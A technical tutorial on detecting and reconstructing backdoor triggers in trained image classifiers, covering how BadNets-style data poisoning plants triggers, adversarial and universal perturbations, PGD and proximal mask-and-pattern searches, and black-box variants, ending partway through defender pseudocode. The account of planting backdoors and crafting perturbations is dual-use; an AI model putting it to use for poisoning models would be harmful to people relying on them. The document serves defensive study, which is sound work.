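# Reconstructing backdoor triggers in image classifiers by projected gradient descent

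## Backdoors, triggers and what the defender has to work with

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the classifier so that it assigns pictures carrying a particular mark, the trigger, to a class of the attacker's choosing but handles all other pictures normally. Trigger reconstruction, which most of the literature calls trigger inversion, is a way to look for that mark using only the finished model and some ordinary pictures. The defender searches for the smallest change that would push pictures of other classes into a given class, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of tampering. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists *Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, as the first approach of this kind.

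### From pixels to class scores

The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 values. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this literature, many of the weights form small filters that respond to the same edge or patch of colour wherever it occurs in the image. The last layer produces one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that sum to 1, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

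Training runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss that is large when the labelled class gets a low score, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is correct, or whether a feature that predicts the label has anything to do with the object in the picture. The network can therefore learn any regularity that lowers the loss, including one added by an attacker who can write to the training set.

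### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard method for planting a backdoor in *BadNets*. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps a small patch on each copy, changes their labels to the class the attacker wants, adds them to the training set and trains as usual.

BadNets first tested its backdoor attack on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. A separate model was trained for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, so that one model would, for instance, classify a triggered 1 as a 5. In each model, at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with an honestly trained network. Poisoned images making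 up a tenth of the training set were enough for the attack to work.

The attacker could not add a separate trigger detector to the network, because the user normally specifies the architecture. The detector had to fit into the ordinary weights, and some first-layer filters in the digit networks did respond specifically to the trigger. In a second experiment, on photographs of US traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. All three models classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

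In that example, "stop sign" is the source class, meaning the picture's true class, and "speed-limit sign" is the target class, meaning the class the trigger makes the model report. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, normally measured on source-class images not used in training. An attacker may want the trigger to work on one source class or several. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) allows any number of source classes, up to every class except the target.

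### Why accuracy on clean images gives no warning

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on images held back from training. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the test doesn't cover the inputs that activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on four recognition tasks, using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image as the trigger. Their backdoored model for 43 kinds of German traffic sign classified 96.51% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.83% for the same model without a backdoor, and the trigger worked 97.40% of the time. The largest loss of clean accuracy across the four tasks was 2.62 percentage points, in a model that recognises the faces of 65 people.

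Accuracy on individual classes can reveal signs of a backdoor. In the bomb-trigger model of Gu and colleagues, average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who knew how accurate a model without the backdoor would be on that class might have become suspicious. However, users rarely have such a model for comparison, and the digit networks show that a backdoor need not reduce accuracy that much.

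The defender also cannot find the trigger by trying every possible patch. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are more than 10^115 different patches, not counting where in the image the patch sits.

### The defender's position after training

Xiang and colleagues distinguish defences that act before or during training, on the finished model before it is used, and while it is in use. Trigger reconstruction belongs to the second group. The defender has the model's weights, and can therefore compute any score or derivative. The defender also has enough computing power to run the search and some clean images, which are correctly labelled and contain no trigger. The defender does not have the training data and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether a backdoor exists at all. The clean images need not come from the original training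 set. Xiang and colleagues suggest that if a vendor trained a dog-breed classifier on one public database, the defender can use another.

Many organisations get finished models from outside vendors or open repositories, or adapt an existing model to a new task, and they often see little or nothing of the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, concentrated on finished models for this reason in the research programme covered by their final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2017 the most popular repository, the Caffe Model Zoo, held 39 models. Gu and colleagues found that one of them did not match its published checksum, and that none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. By 2025 Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts models for others to download, counted more than 2 million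 public models.

Adapting a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

There is little evidence that anyone plants backdoors outside the laboratory. NIST notes that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The documented cases it describes involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from new data after release, and none involves an image classifier. A dormant backdoor would leave little to document, so the short list is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Still, the case for scanning rests far more on the opportunity for attack and the possible damage than on recorded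 incidents.

### Gradients, perturbations and projected gradient descent

Training a network uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss changes as each individual weight changes. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and it can also compute the gradient with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. The input gradient measures how the loss changes as each individual pixel gets slightly brighter. A defender can use it to search the space of images directly instead of guessing at patches.

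Attackers used the input gradient before defenders did. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of an image by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A shift about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the GoogLeNet classifier's answer. They attribute this to the number of inputs. If a unit adds up *n* inputs with weights of average magnitude *m*, and each input shifts by ε in the unfavourable direction, the sum moves by ε*mn*, which can be large when *n* is large even if no single pixel changes visibly. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, is tailored to one image and works on models that nobody has tampered with.

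A single step is crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones and, after each, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto it. If $S$ lets each pixel move by at most 0.03 from its original value, and a step moves a pixel from its original 0.50 to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53. The plus sign makes the loss on the correct label grow, so any wrong answer counts as success. Replacing $y$ with a target class and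 the plus sign with a minus steers the image into that class instead. Trigger reconstruction adapts this targeted form.

PGD dependably finds a strong solution, even though the loss surface of a neural network has many peaks and valleys. When Mądry and colleagues ran it with around 100,000 restarts from random points, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points lay far apart, however, which is a reason not to expect a search to return an attacker's exact pattern. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used and powerful attack among those that rely on gradients alone.

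A trigger differs from these perturbations because the same change works on many images. Such changes also exist in models without backdoors. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation, below a fixed size, that alters the model's answer on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that moves the image across a class boundary, then projects the total back to the size limit. Using 10,000 images and changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of roughly 250, they found perturbations that changed the answers of six normally trained networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of new images.

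A single small change that fools a model on most images is not evidence of a backdoor, because clean models are also vulnerable to such universal perturbations. A universal perturbation spreads over the whole picture and need only produce some wrong answer, whereas a typical trigger changes a few pixels and always leads to the same class. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fooled images mostly ended up in a few dominant classes, so even a clean model has classes that are easier to reach than others. A detector therefore has to compare how large a change each class requires.

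### The trigger as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues built that comparison on a geometrical picture. The classifier divides the space of all images into regions, one per class. To get from the other regions into the region of class A, a single change must normally be large enough to override whatever the pictures show. A backdoor opens a short way in: add the trigger, and a picture lands in A wherever it started. Write $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the size of the smallest single change that sends images of all other classes to class $t$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger, which in *Neural Cleanse* means roughly the number of pixels it overwrites. If $t$ is the target of a backdoor, then

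$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left half holds almost by definition. The trigger is itself a change that produces the target label, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. The bound is approximate in practice only because triggers sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues required their search to succeed on more than 99% of clean images, a threshold that their own traffic-sign trigger, at 97.40%, would narrowly miss.

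The right half is an empirical assumption, supported by experiments. No theorem rules out a clean model in which a small change is enough to reach some class, and small patterns that nobody planted do sometimes work as triggers. But in all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues examined, the change they recovered for the target class was much smaller than the smallest one for any other class.

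A defender has to assume something about the attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such an assumption, a backdoor cannot be told apart from a naturally occurring feature of the data. One assumption behind the inequality is that the trigger is small. Attackers have a motive to keep it small, since a large patch is easier to notice, but it must be small relative to the change needed to reach the other classes, which differs from model to model. Whether a trigger counts as small also depends on how size is measured. A faint pattern laid over the entire picture alters every pixel, so it is enormous when measured by the number of pixels changed. Xiang and colleagues, who were looking for imperceptible patterns of this sort, measured the magnitude of the added values instead.

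The argument also assumes that the trigger is the same fixed pattern in every image. NIST points out that most defences share this assumption and that newer triggers may not fit it, because they can change position or vary with the image.

Finally, detection requires that few classes be infected, because a small value stands out only against larger ones. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who values stealth will not plant many backdoors in one model. But Gu and colleagues had already built a digit classifier in which the trigger turns every digit into the next one up, with over 99% success, so every class is a target. The inequality also no longer applies. The trigger sends only the 3s to class 4, so its size puts no limit on the change needed to send all digits there. The same problem arises whenever an attacker restricts the trigger to one source class. Xiang and colleagues avoid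 it by comparing each pair of source and target classes separately, using only images of the source class. In the ten-digit example, the shortcut then appears in 10 of the 90 pairs, and the other 80 still show how large an ordinary change is.

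## The optimisation problem and its gradient steps

To measure how large a change a pair of classes requires, the defender has to restate "the smallest trigger that works" as a quantity that gradient steps can reduce. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this in *Neural Cleanse* by splitting a candidate trigger into two arrays. The pattern $d$ holds pixel values. The mask $m$ holds numbers from 0 to 1, which set how far the pattern overwrites the image at each position:

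$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,d_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel and $c$ is its colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the original pixel with the pattern, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.25 mixes one quarter of the pattern with three quarters of the original. The three colour channels of a pixel share one mask value, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

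Attackers usually stamp a solid patch, whose mask contains only zeros and ones. The defender also allows values in between because a gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a mask value limited to zero or one cannot change by a small amount.

For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,d}\;\; \frac{1}{|X_s|}\sum_{x\in X_s}\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j} \qquad\text{with } 0\le m\le 1,\;\; 0\le d\le 255$$

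$X_s$ is a set of clean images of the source class and $f$ is the model, whose weights stay fixed. The classification loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns the stamped image to $t$. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the L1 norm of the mask, which equals the sum of the mask values because none of them is negative. Wang, Yao and colleagues averaged over images of every class except $t$, but this version uses one source class at a time, as Xiang and colleagues do.

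If the weight $\lambda$ is 0.01, covering one more pixel completely improves the objective only when it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. A value of $\lambda$ means little outside its own set-up. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, a separate team from that of *Neural Cleanse*) adds up the loss over the images instead of averaging it, so with 50 images the same $\lambda$ counts for a fiftieth as much relative to the loss.

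The penalty also measures the sum of the mask values, not the number of pixels. A hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.1 receive the same penalty as ten pixels with a value of 1, so the search can return a faint, spread-out pattern where the attacker used a solid patch. This is one reason later methods add further penalties.

### Measuring whether the trigger works

The defender wants to measure the share of images that change class. A gradient method can't use this share because it stays constant until an image crosses a decision boundary, then jumps. Each method therefore uses a smooth loss instead.

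Let $z_j$ be the model's raw score for class $j$ before the softmax function, known as a logit, and let $p_t$ be the softmax score of the target class. *Neural Cleanse* uses cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. Xiang and colleagues minimise $-p_t$, the target-class probability with its sign reversed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a margin between logits:

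$$\max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} z_j - z_t,\; -\tau\Big\}$$

This loss falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and it stops falling once the target's logit is larger by $\tau$, a margin the defender chooses.

All three losses serve the same goal, but they differ in how strongly each image influences the search. The gradient with respect to $z_t$ has magnitude $1-p_t$ for cross-entropy and $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the target probability. For the margin loss, the magnitude is 1 until the target class leads by the required margin, and 0 after that.

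| Loss | Pull when $p_t=0.001$ | Pull when $p_t=0.5$ | Pull when $p_t=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Target probability | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1, or 0 if the lead is already $\tau$ | 1, or 0 if the lead is already $\tau$ |

At the start of a search, most images look nothing like the target class, so $p_t$ is tiny. Under the target-probability loss, these images contribute little to the gradient, and the few already near the decision boundary largely determine each step. This matters little if the defender only needs to flip most of the images, as Xiang and colleagues do. The loss would be a poor fit for the 99% flip rate that Wang, Yao and colleagues require, because the last images left to flip contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

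Xiang and colleagues note a different drawback of their loss, which is that images keep contributing to it after they have changed class. They tried one variant that averages only over images that have not yet flipped, and another that leaves out images the model misclassifies to begin with. On 25 models with a four-pixel backdoor trigger, detection was correct for 92% with the original loss and the first variant, and for 96% with the second, a difference of one model. None of the three led to a false detection on any of 25 clean models. The researchers conclude that the choice of loss matters little, because the trigger for a backdoored pair is so much smaller than the others that any reasonable loss reveals it. However, they tested only variants of a single loss, not cross-entropy or the margin.

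Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the margin in two searches. The first uses the targeted form above to find, for each image separately, a masked change that sends it to class $t$. The second looks for one shared change that moves all images of other classes away from their current labels, to any class, while images already in $t$ stay there. If $t$ is the target of a backdoor, the easiest way to move the other images is to activate the backdoor, so the separate and shared changes produce similar activity inside the network.

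### Adding to the image instead of overwriting it

Xiang and colleagues do without a mask. Their candidate trigger is a single array $v$, which they add to the image and clip to the valid range:

$$x' = [\,x+v\,]_c$$

The search starts at $v=0$ and takes gradient steps to increase the average target probability. After each step, it computes the fraction of source-class images now classified as $t$, and it stops once this fraction reaches a set level $\pi$, normally 0.8. The objective has no size penalty. The perturbation grows as the search proceeds, and its size when the search stops is the measurement.

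This removes $\lambda$ from the problem to avoid the search for a suitable weight that a penalty or an explicit size limit would require. The resulting perturbation is small but not necessarily the smallest possible, and it depends on the step size. Very small steps make the search slow, while large ones overshoot, flipping far more than 80% of images with a larger perturbation than necessary. Xiang and colleagues suggest a line search, which tries several step lengths and picks a suitable one. They also cap the size of $v$ so that the loop ends even if the required share cannot be reached.

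Detection was not very sensitive to the level $\pi$, and never fell below 80% on the four-pixel models as $\pi$ varied from 0.4 to 0.9. Stopping early also kept the estimated trigger small even when the planted one was large. In one test, the attacker's faint chessboard pattern had an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of 1.2, about as large as the change that ordinary class pairs required. The search recovered a chessboard with a norm of about 0.1, because the backdoor responded to a much weaker version of the pattern than the attacker had used.

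Overwriting gives every image the same final pixel values, whereas the additive form adds the same perturbation to every image. An added value can imitate a white or black patch because clipping sets each pixel to the end of its range, but no single added value turns pixels of differing brightness into the same mid-grey. Xiang and colleagues' additive search failed on a backdoor that replaced a local patch, but succeeded when they added the perturbation to the output of the first convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. Overwriting through a mask suits a small visible patch, while the additive form suits faint changes across the whole image.

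### Deriving the alternating update

The mask problem has two sets of unknowns, a penalty and hard limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues handle it by alternating: they improve the mask with the pattern held fixed, then the pattern with the mask held fixed. Let $F(m,d)$ stand for the classification loss without the penalty, and $\mu$ for the step size. The mask first takes an ordinary gradient step to a provisional point

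$$a = m - \mu\,\nabla_m F(m,d)$$

This point ignores the penalty and may lie outside the allowed range. The proximal step corrects both faults at once. It picks the allowed mask $u$ that best balances a low penalty against staying close to $a$:

$$m^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{0\le u\le 1}\;\; \lambda\sum_i u_i + \frac{1}{2\mu}\sum_i (u_i-a_i)^2$$

Each term involves only one mask value, so the problem splits into a separate small problem for each pixel. Leave the limits aside for a moment. The derivative with respect to $u_i$ is $\lambda + (u_i-a_i)/\mu$, which is zero at $u_i = a_i-\mu\lambda$. The expression is a parabola in $u_i$, so if its lowest point falls outside the interval from 0 to 1, the best allowed value is the nearer end of the interval. Hence

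$$m_i^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(a_i-\mu\lambda\big)$$

Each update takes a gradient step, subtracts $\lambda$ times the step size, and clips the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' formula also pulls negative values up towards zero, but the clip sets those values to zero anyway.

The pattern has no penalty, only limits, so its update is shorter:

$$d^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\big(d-\mu\,\nabla_d F(m^{\text{new}},d)\big)$$

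The pattern update uses projection, the special case of a proximal step in which the penalty is zero inside the allowed set and infinite outside it. The solution is then the allowed point nearest to $a$, as in PGD.

For the mask, projected gradient descent and the proximal method give the same update even when $\lambda$ is positive. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask values, so its gradient is $\lambda$ for every value. Projected gradient descent on the complete objective would therefore move to $m-\mu(\nabla_m F+\lambda)$ and clip, as the proximal method does. The methods differ for variables that can take either sign, such as the additive $v$ with an L1 penalty, because the penalty then has a kink at zero. Fixed-length gradient steps jump back and forth across the kink, while a proximal step sets small values to exactly zero.

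For example, if the step size is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the update subtracts $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ from each mask value after its gradient step.

| Old mask value | Gradient of the loss | After the gradient step | After subtracting 0.05 | New mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −3 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1 |

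The pixel with a gradient of 0 has no effect on the classification, so the penalty alone removes it. A mask value grows only if its gradient is below $-\lambda$, here −0.5. A pixel with a gradient of −0.3 would help the trigger, but its mask value would still shrink because the penalty outweighs the benefit.

### Why a mask value of zero freezes the pattern

Let $g_{i,j,c}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stamped image. For a single image, the chain rule gives

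$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_{i,j}} = \sum_c g_{i,j,c}\,\big(d_{i,j,c}-x_{i,j,c}\big) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d_{i,j,c}} = m_{i,j}\,g_{i,j,c}$$

The gradient with respect to the pattern contains the mask as a factor. Where the mask is 0, the pattern value has no influence on the image, so its gradient is 0 and its colour stops changing. The mask value still has a gradient, but it depends on the colour at which the pattern froze. A pixel that would be an effective trigger in yellow can therefore keep a mask value of 0 indefinitely because its pattern value is blue.

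This makes the starting point important. If the mask begins at zero everywhere, the first step opens only those pixels where the initial colours already lower the loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit of mask. If the pattern also begins as a copy of the image, $d-x$ is zero and neither the mask nor the pattern changes. It is safer to start every pixel with a mask value well above zero and a random colour, and to keep $\lambda$ low until the trigger works. Using several random starts guards against an unlucky set of colours and against the problem's other local optima. Updating the mask before the pattern also helps a little, because a pixel that has just reopened can then adjust its colour in the same round.

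The additive search avoids this difficulty because the derivative of $x+v$ with respect to $v$ is 1. Each pixel therefore receives a gradient even at $v=0$, unless clipping has already set it to the minimum or maximum of its range.

The same frozen pattern can also occur in sparse attacks on individual images. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) writes the change to an image as a magnitude array multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones. An array of continuous scores determines the mask. After each gradient step on the scores, the method sets the mask to 1 at the highest-scoring pixels, up to a fixed number, and to 0 elsewhere. This projection caps the number of changed pixels directly, so no $\lambda$ is needed, but nearly all magnitudes receive no gradient at any given step.

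To fix this, Zhong and Liu calculate the magnitude gradient as if the projection had not taken place, multiplying by the continuous scores, squashed into the range 0 to 1, instead of by the hard mask. This keeps updating every pixel towards a useful value, even while the pixel is switched off. They found that this dense gradient is better for exploration and the ordinary sparse one for refinement, so they run attacks with both. A hard mask can also get stuck, because small changes in the scores leave the ranking unchanged. If the attack is still failing and the mask has not changed for three consecutive steps, they redraw the scores at random. An earlier method, *SAIF* (2022), also separates a sparse mask from the perturbation, with one limit on the number of pixels and another on the change to each. According to Zhong and Liu, it tends to get trapped in local minima.

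Both methods look for a change that fools the model on one image, not for a trigger. Averaging the loss over a set of clean images would adapt their updates to a trigger search. The defender would then have to choose the number of pixels in advance, whereas the penalised search finds the trigger's size.

### Step sizes, the penalty weight and when to stop

The two gradients above differ greatly in scale if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The mask's gradient contains the factor $d-x$, which can be as large as 255, while the mask only ranges from 0 to 1. The pattern's gradient contains the factor $m$, which is at most 1, while the pattern ranges from 0 to 255. Relative to these ranges, a shared step size can move the mask about 65,000 times as far as the pattern. Scaling pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 removes most of the imbalance, and separate step sizes for the mask and pattern correct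 the rest.

Wang, Yao and colleagues use Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each variable's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Adam makes the search less sensitive to gradient scale, but it also rescales the loss gradient, so subtracting a fixed $\mu\lambda$ afterwards, as in the proximal formula, no longer applies the intended penalty. Adding $\lambda$ to the mask gradient before Adam processes it, and clipping after the step, restores the balance between loss and penalty. Plain gradient steps are easier to reason about but need more tuning.

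No single value of $\lambda$ suits all classes. If it is too high, the mask vanishes before the trigger works, and if it is too low, the trigger works but is larger than necessary. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search to hold the success rate above 99%, and they report that detection is not sensitive to the exact threshold. A simple rule is to raise $\lambda$ while the success rate is above the threshold and lower it when the rate falls below. This adjustment also helps the defender compare mask sizes across classes, because a mask that flips 99% of images is not comparable with one that flips 60%.

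When the weight $\lambda$ is fixed, its value can affect the verdict. Xiang and colleagues ran the *Neural Cleanse* search on 25 clean models with two values. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, the default in the published code, the search correctly cleared 84% of the models, and with 1.0 it cleared 76%. The gap is two models, which is only weak evidence that the lower value is worse. For some classes, the search hit its size cap without reaching the required success rate. A scan has to record these cases as failures rather than as very large triggers, which would distort the comparison.

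There is no standard number of steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 for a related search that needs no clean images and looks for changes that activate the network's internal neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues run theirs until it converges, but they observed that the first few iterations yield an approximate solution and the rest mostly refine it. A rough ranking of classes by trigger size therefore takes far fewer iterations than a finished trigger. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the infected class settled near its final rank after roughly 12 iterations.

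The defender also needs only a few clean images. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of images per class on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Ten were enough to detect more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors, and the rate levelled off above about 25. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured their detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. On CIFAR-10 models the AUC was 0.96 with one image per class, 0.98 with two and 1 with five.

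These figures concern detection, which can succeed even with an inaccurate trigger. Reconstruction is less reliable with a small set of images, because the search may find a patch that exploits peculiarities of those few images. Such a patch has a high success rate on the images used in the search but may work poorly on others. Testing the finished trigger on clean images kept out of the search reveals the problem.

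### A fixed budget and a single image

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, take the reduction in data to its limit. Their method, SmoothInv, starts from one clean image on which the backdoor works. It uses an additive change $p$, with no mask and no penalty. The size is fixed from the outset by a budget $\epsilon$ on the L2 norm:

$$\min_{\|p\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log G(x+p)_t$$

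Here $G(x+p)_t$ is the target-class score of a modified model $G$. Each step moves $p$ a fixed distance against the gradient. If the norm of $p$ then exceeds the budget $\epsilon$, the projection multiplies $p$ by $\epsilon/\|p\|_2$, which shrinks it back to the boundary without changing its direction. Sun and Kolter take 400 steps of length $\epsilon/20$ and try budgets of 5 and 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

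Such a budget does not favour a patch over diffuse noise. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 5 can switch 25 colour values from black to white, or shift all 150,528 of them by about 1.3% of their range. Plain PGD on one image tends to produce the second kind of change, the diffuse noise of an ordinary adversarial perturbation. SmoothInv relies on $G$ to steer the optimisation away from such noise. $G$ averages the backdoored model's output over 40 copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

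The noise works because it harms normal recognition more than the backdoor. Sun and Kolter tested a classifier for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a nine-pixel backdoor trigger. At a moderate noise level, the classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped from 69% to 3%, but the trigger still worked on 95% of images. The smoothed gradient therefore points mostly towards the trigger. An optional version first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This preserves clean accuracy and often gives clearer pictures, but the recovered triggers had lower success rates.

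For the nine-pixel backdoor, the changes recovered from single images had an average success rate of 99.5% on other images, compared with 84.1% for PGD without smoothing. For a model with a polygon trigger, the rates were 88% with smoothing and 36% without. The *Neural Cleanse* search, restricted to the same single image, reached 0% for the nine-pixel backdoor and 12.2% for the polygon trigger. This shows how badly a mask search can overfit to one image, but it is little evidence of how *Neural Cleanse* performs under normal conditions, where it has many images.

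The claim that SmoothInv needs only one image must also be qualified, because Sun and Kolter kept the best of eight combinations of budget and noise level for each starting image, judged by success on other images. They also assumed that the target class was known. A defender who doesn't know it cannot identify it by comparing trigger sizes, since the budget sets them, and has to test whether each recovered change works on other clean images. In one case the recovered change was more effective than the planted trigger (88.2% against 54%), so it cannot have been just a copy of that trigger. SmoothInv fails on backdoors that warp the image or apply a colour filter.

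### When the defender can only ask for predictions

All the methods so far use backpropagation, which requires the model's weights. A customer of an online service may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the mask-and-pattern search to this case. Its method, B3D, needs the predicted probability of every class but no gradients.

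Instead of one mask, B3D maintains a probability for each mask entry that the entry is 1. Each round draws 50 random masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, stamps the current pattern through each mask, and queries the model to compute the objective. The gradient estimate for the mask is

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} F_k\cdot 2\,(m_k-q)$$

where $m_k$ is the $k$-th random mask, $F_k$ its objective value, including the penalty, and $q$ the array of current probabilities. If masks that include a particular pixel tend to have a high objective value, the estimate for that pixel is positive, and the update makes the pixel less likely. B3D estimates the pattern's gradient in a similar way from 50 random disturbances of the pattern, and Adam then uses both estimates. Each update therefore takes 100 evaluations of the objective, and each evaluation requires a query for every image in the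 batch.

Despite its noisy estimates, B3D detected backdoors about as well as the gradient-based search. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 97.5% of 200 models as clean or backdoored, compared with 95% for *Neural Cleanse*. Both methods scored 100% on German traffic signs and 96% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Dong and colleagues also built a version that generates its own images instead of using clean ones, with nearly the same accuracy.

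The CIFAR-10 difference came mostly from false alarms. Of 50 clean models, *Neural Cleanse* flagged eight and B3D flagged two. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the relaxed mask, which allows values between 0 and 1. The search can then sometimes reach an uninfected class with a faint mask whose sum is unusually low, although it looks nothing like a patch. B3D draws its masks from zeros and ones and is less prone to this. The explanation fits the faint masks they obtained from *Neural Cleanse*, but they did not test it separately from the other differences between the methods. A defender with access to the weights can still check whether a small mask sum comes from a few strong pixels or many weak ones.

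More recent methods need even less access to the model. *AEVA* detects backdoors in models that return only the final label. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local optimum. DeBackdoor still scores candidates by the model's probabilities, as Hwang and Seok (2026) explain in *What Response Marginals Miss*.

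Hwang and Seok also asked how many label-only queries any method would need, regardless of how much computation it does between them. They built two families of 48 possible models with the same trigger success rates and, for each query, the same overall mix of returned labels. Finding a working trigger with certainty takes at most 5 queries in one family and 15 in the other. If the defender learns only whether the returned label was the target class, both families require 47. Much of the information is therefore in which non-target class the model returns, so a defender limited to labels should record the class and not just whether the trigger worked. The setting is idealised because the defender knows the complete list of possible models in advance.

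### The complete search for one class pair

The following pseudocode is for a defender who has the model's weights. It uses the proximal mask update, separate step sizes and an adjustable $\lambda$. Pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1. The factor of 1.5 and the range for the starting mask are illustrative. If the mask becomes zero everywhere, the search redraws it, because the pattern could not recover by itself.

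```
INPUTS
  f              trained classifier with fixed weights
  s, t           source class and target class
  X_search       clean images of class s that f classifies correctly
  X_check        further images of the same kind, not used in the search
  loss           cross-entropy, target probability or logit margin
  mu_m, mu_d     step sizes for the mask and the pattern
  lambda_0       starting weight of the sparsity penalty (above 0)
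  goal           required success rate, for example 0.99
  T, K           maximum number of steps; steps between checks
  P, R           checks allowed without progress; number of random starts

stamp(x, m, d) = (1 - m) * x + m * d

best = none
best_size = infinity

for start = 1 to R:
    m = random values from 0.3 to 0.7, one per pixel
    d = random values from 0 to 1, one per pixel and colour
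    lambda = lambda_0
    run_size = infinity
    stalled = 0

    for step = 1 to T:
        B = random batch of images from X_search

        # Mask: gradient step, penalty, projection
        g_m = gradient with respect to m of
              the mean of loss(f(stamp(x, m, d)), t) over x in B
        m = clip(m - mu_m * g_m - mu_m * lambda, 0, 1)

        # If nothing is left of the mask, draw a new one
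        if every value of m is 0:
            m = random values from 0.3 to 0.7, one per pixel
            lambda = lambda / 1.5

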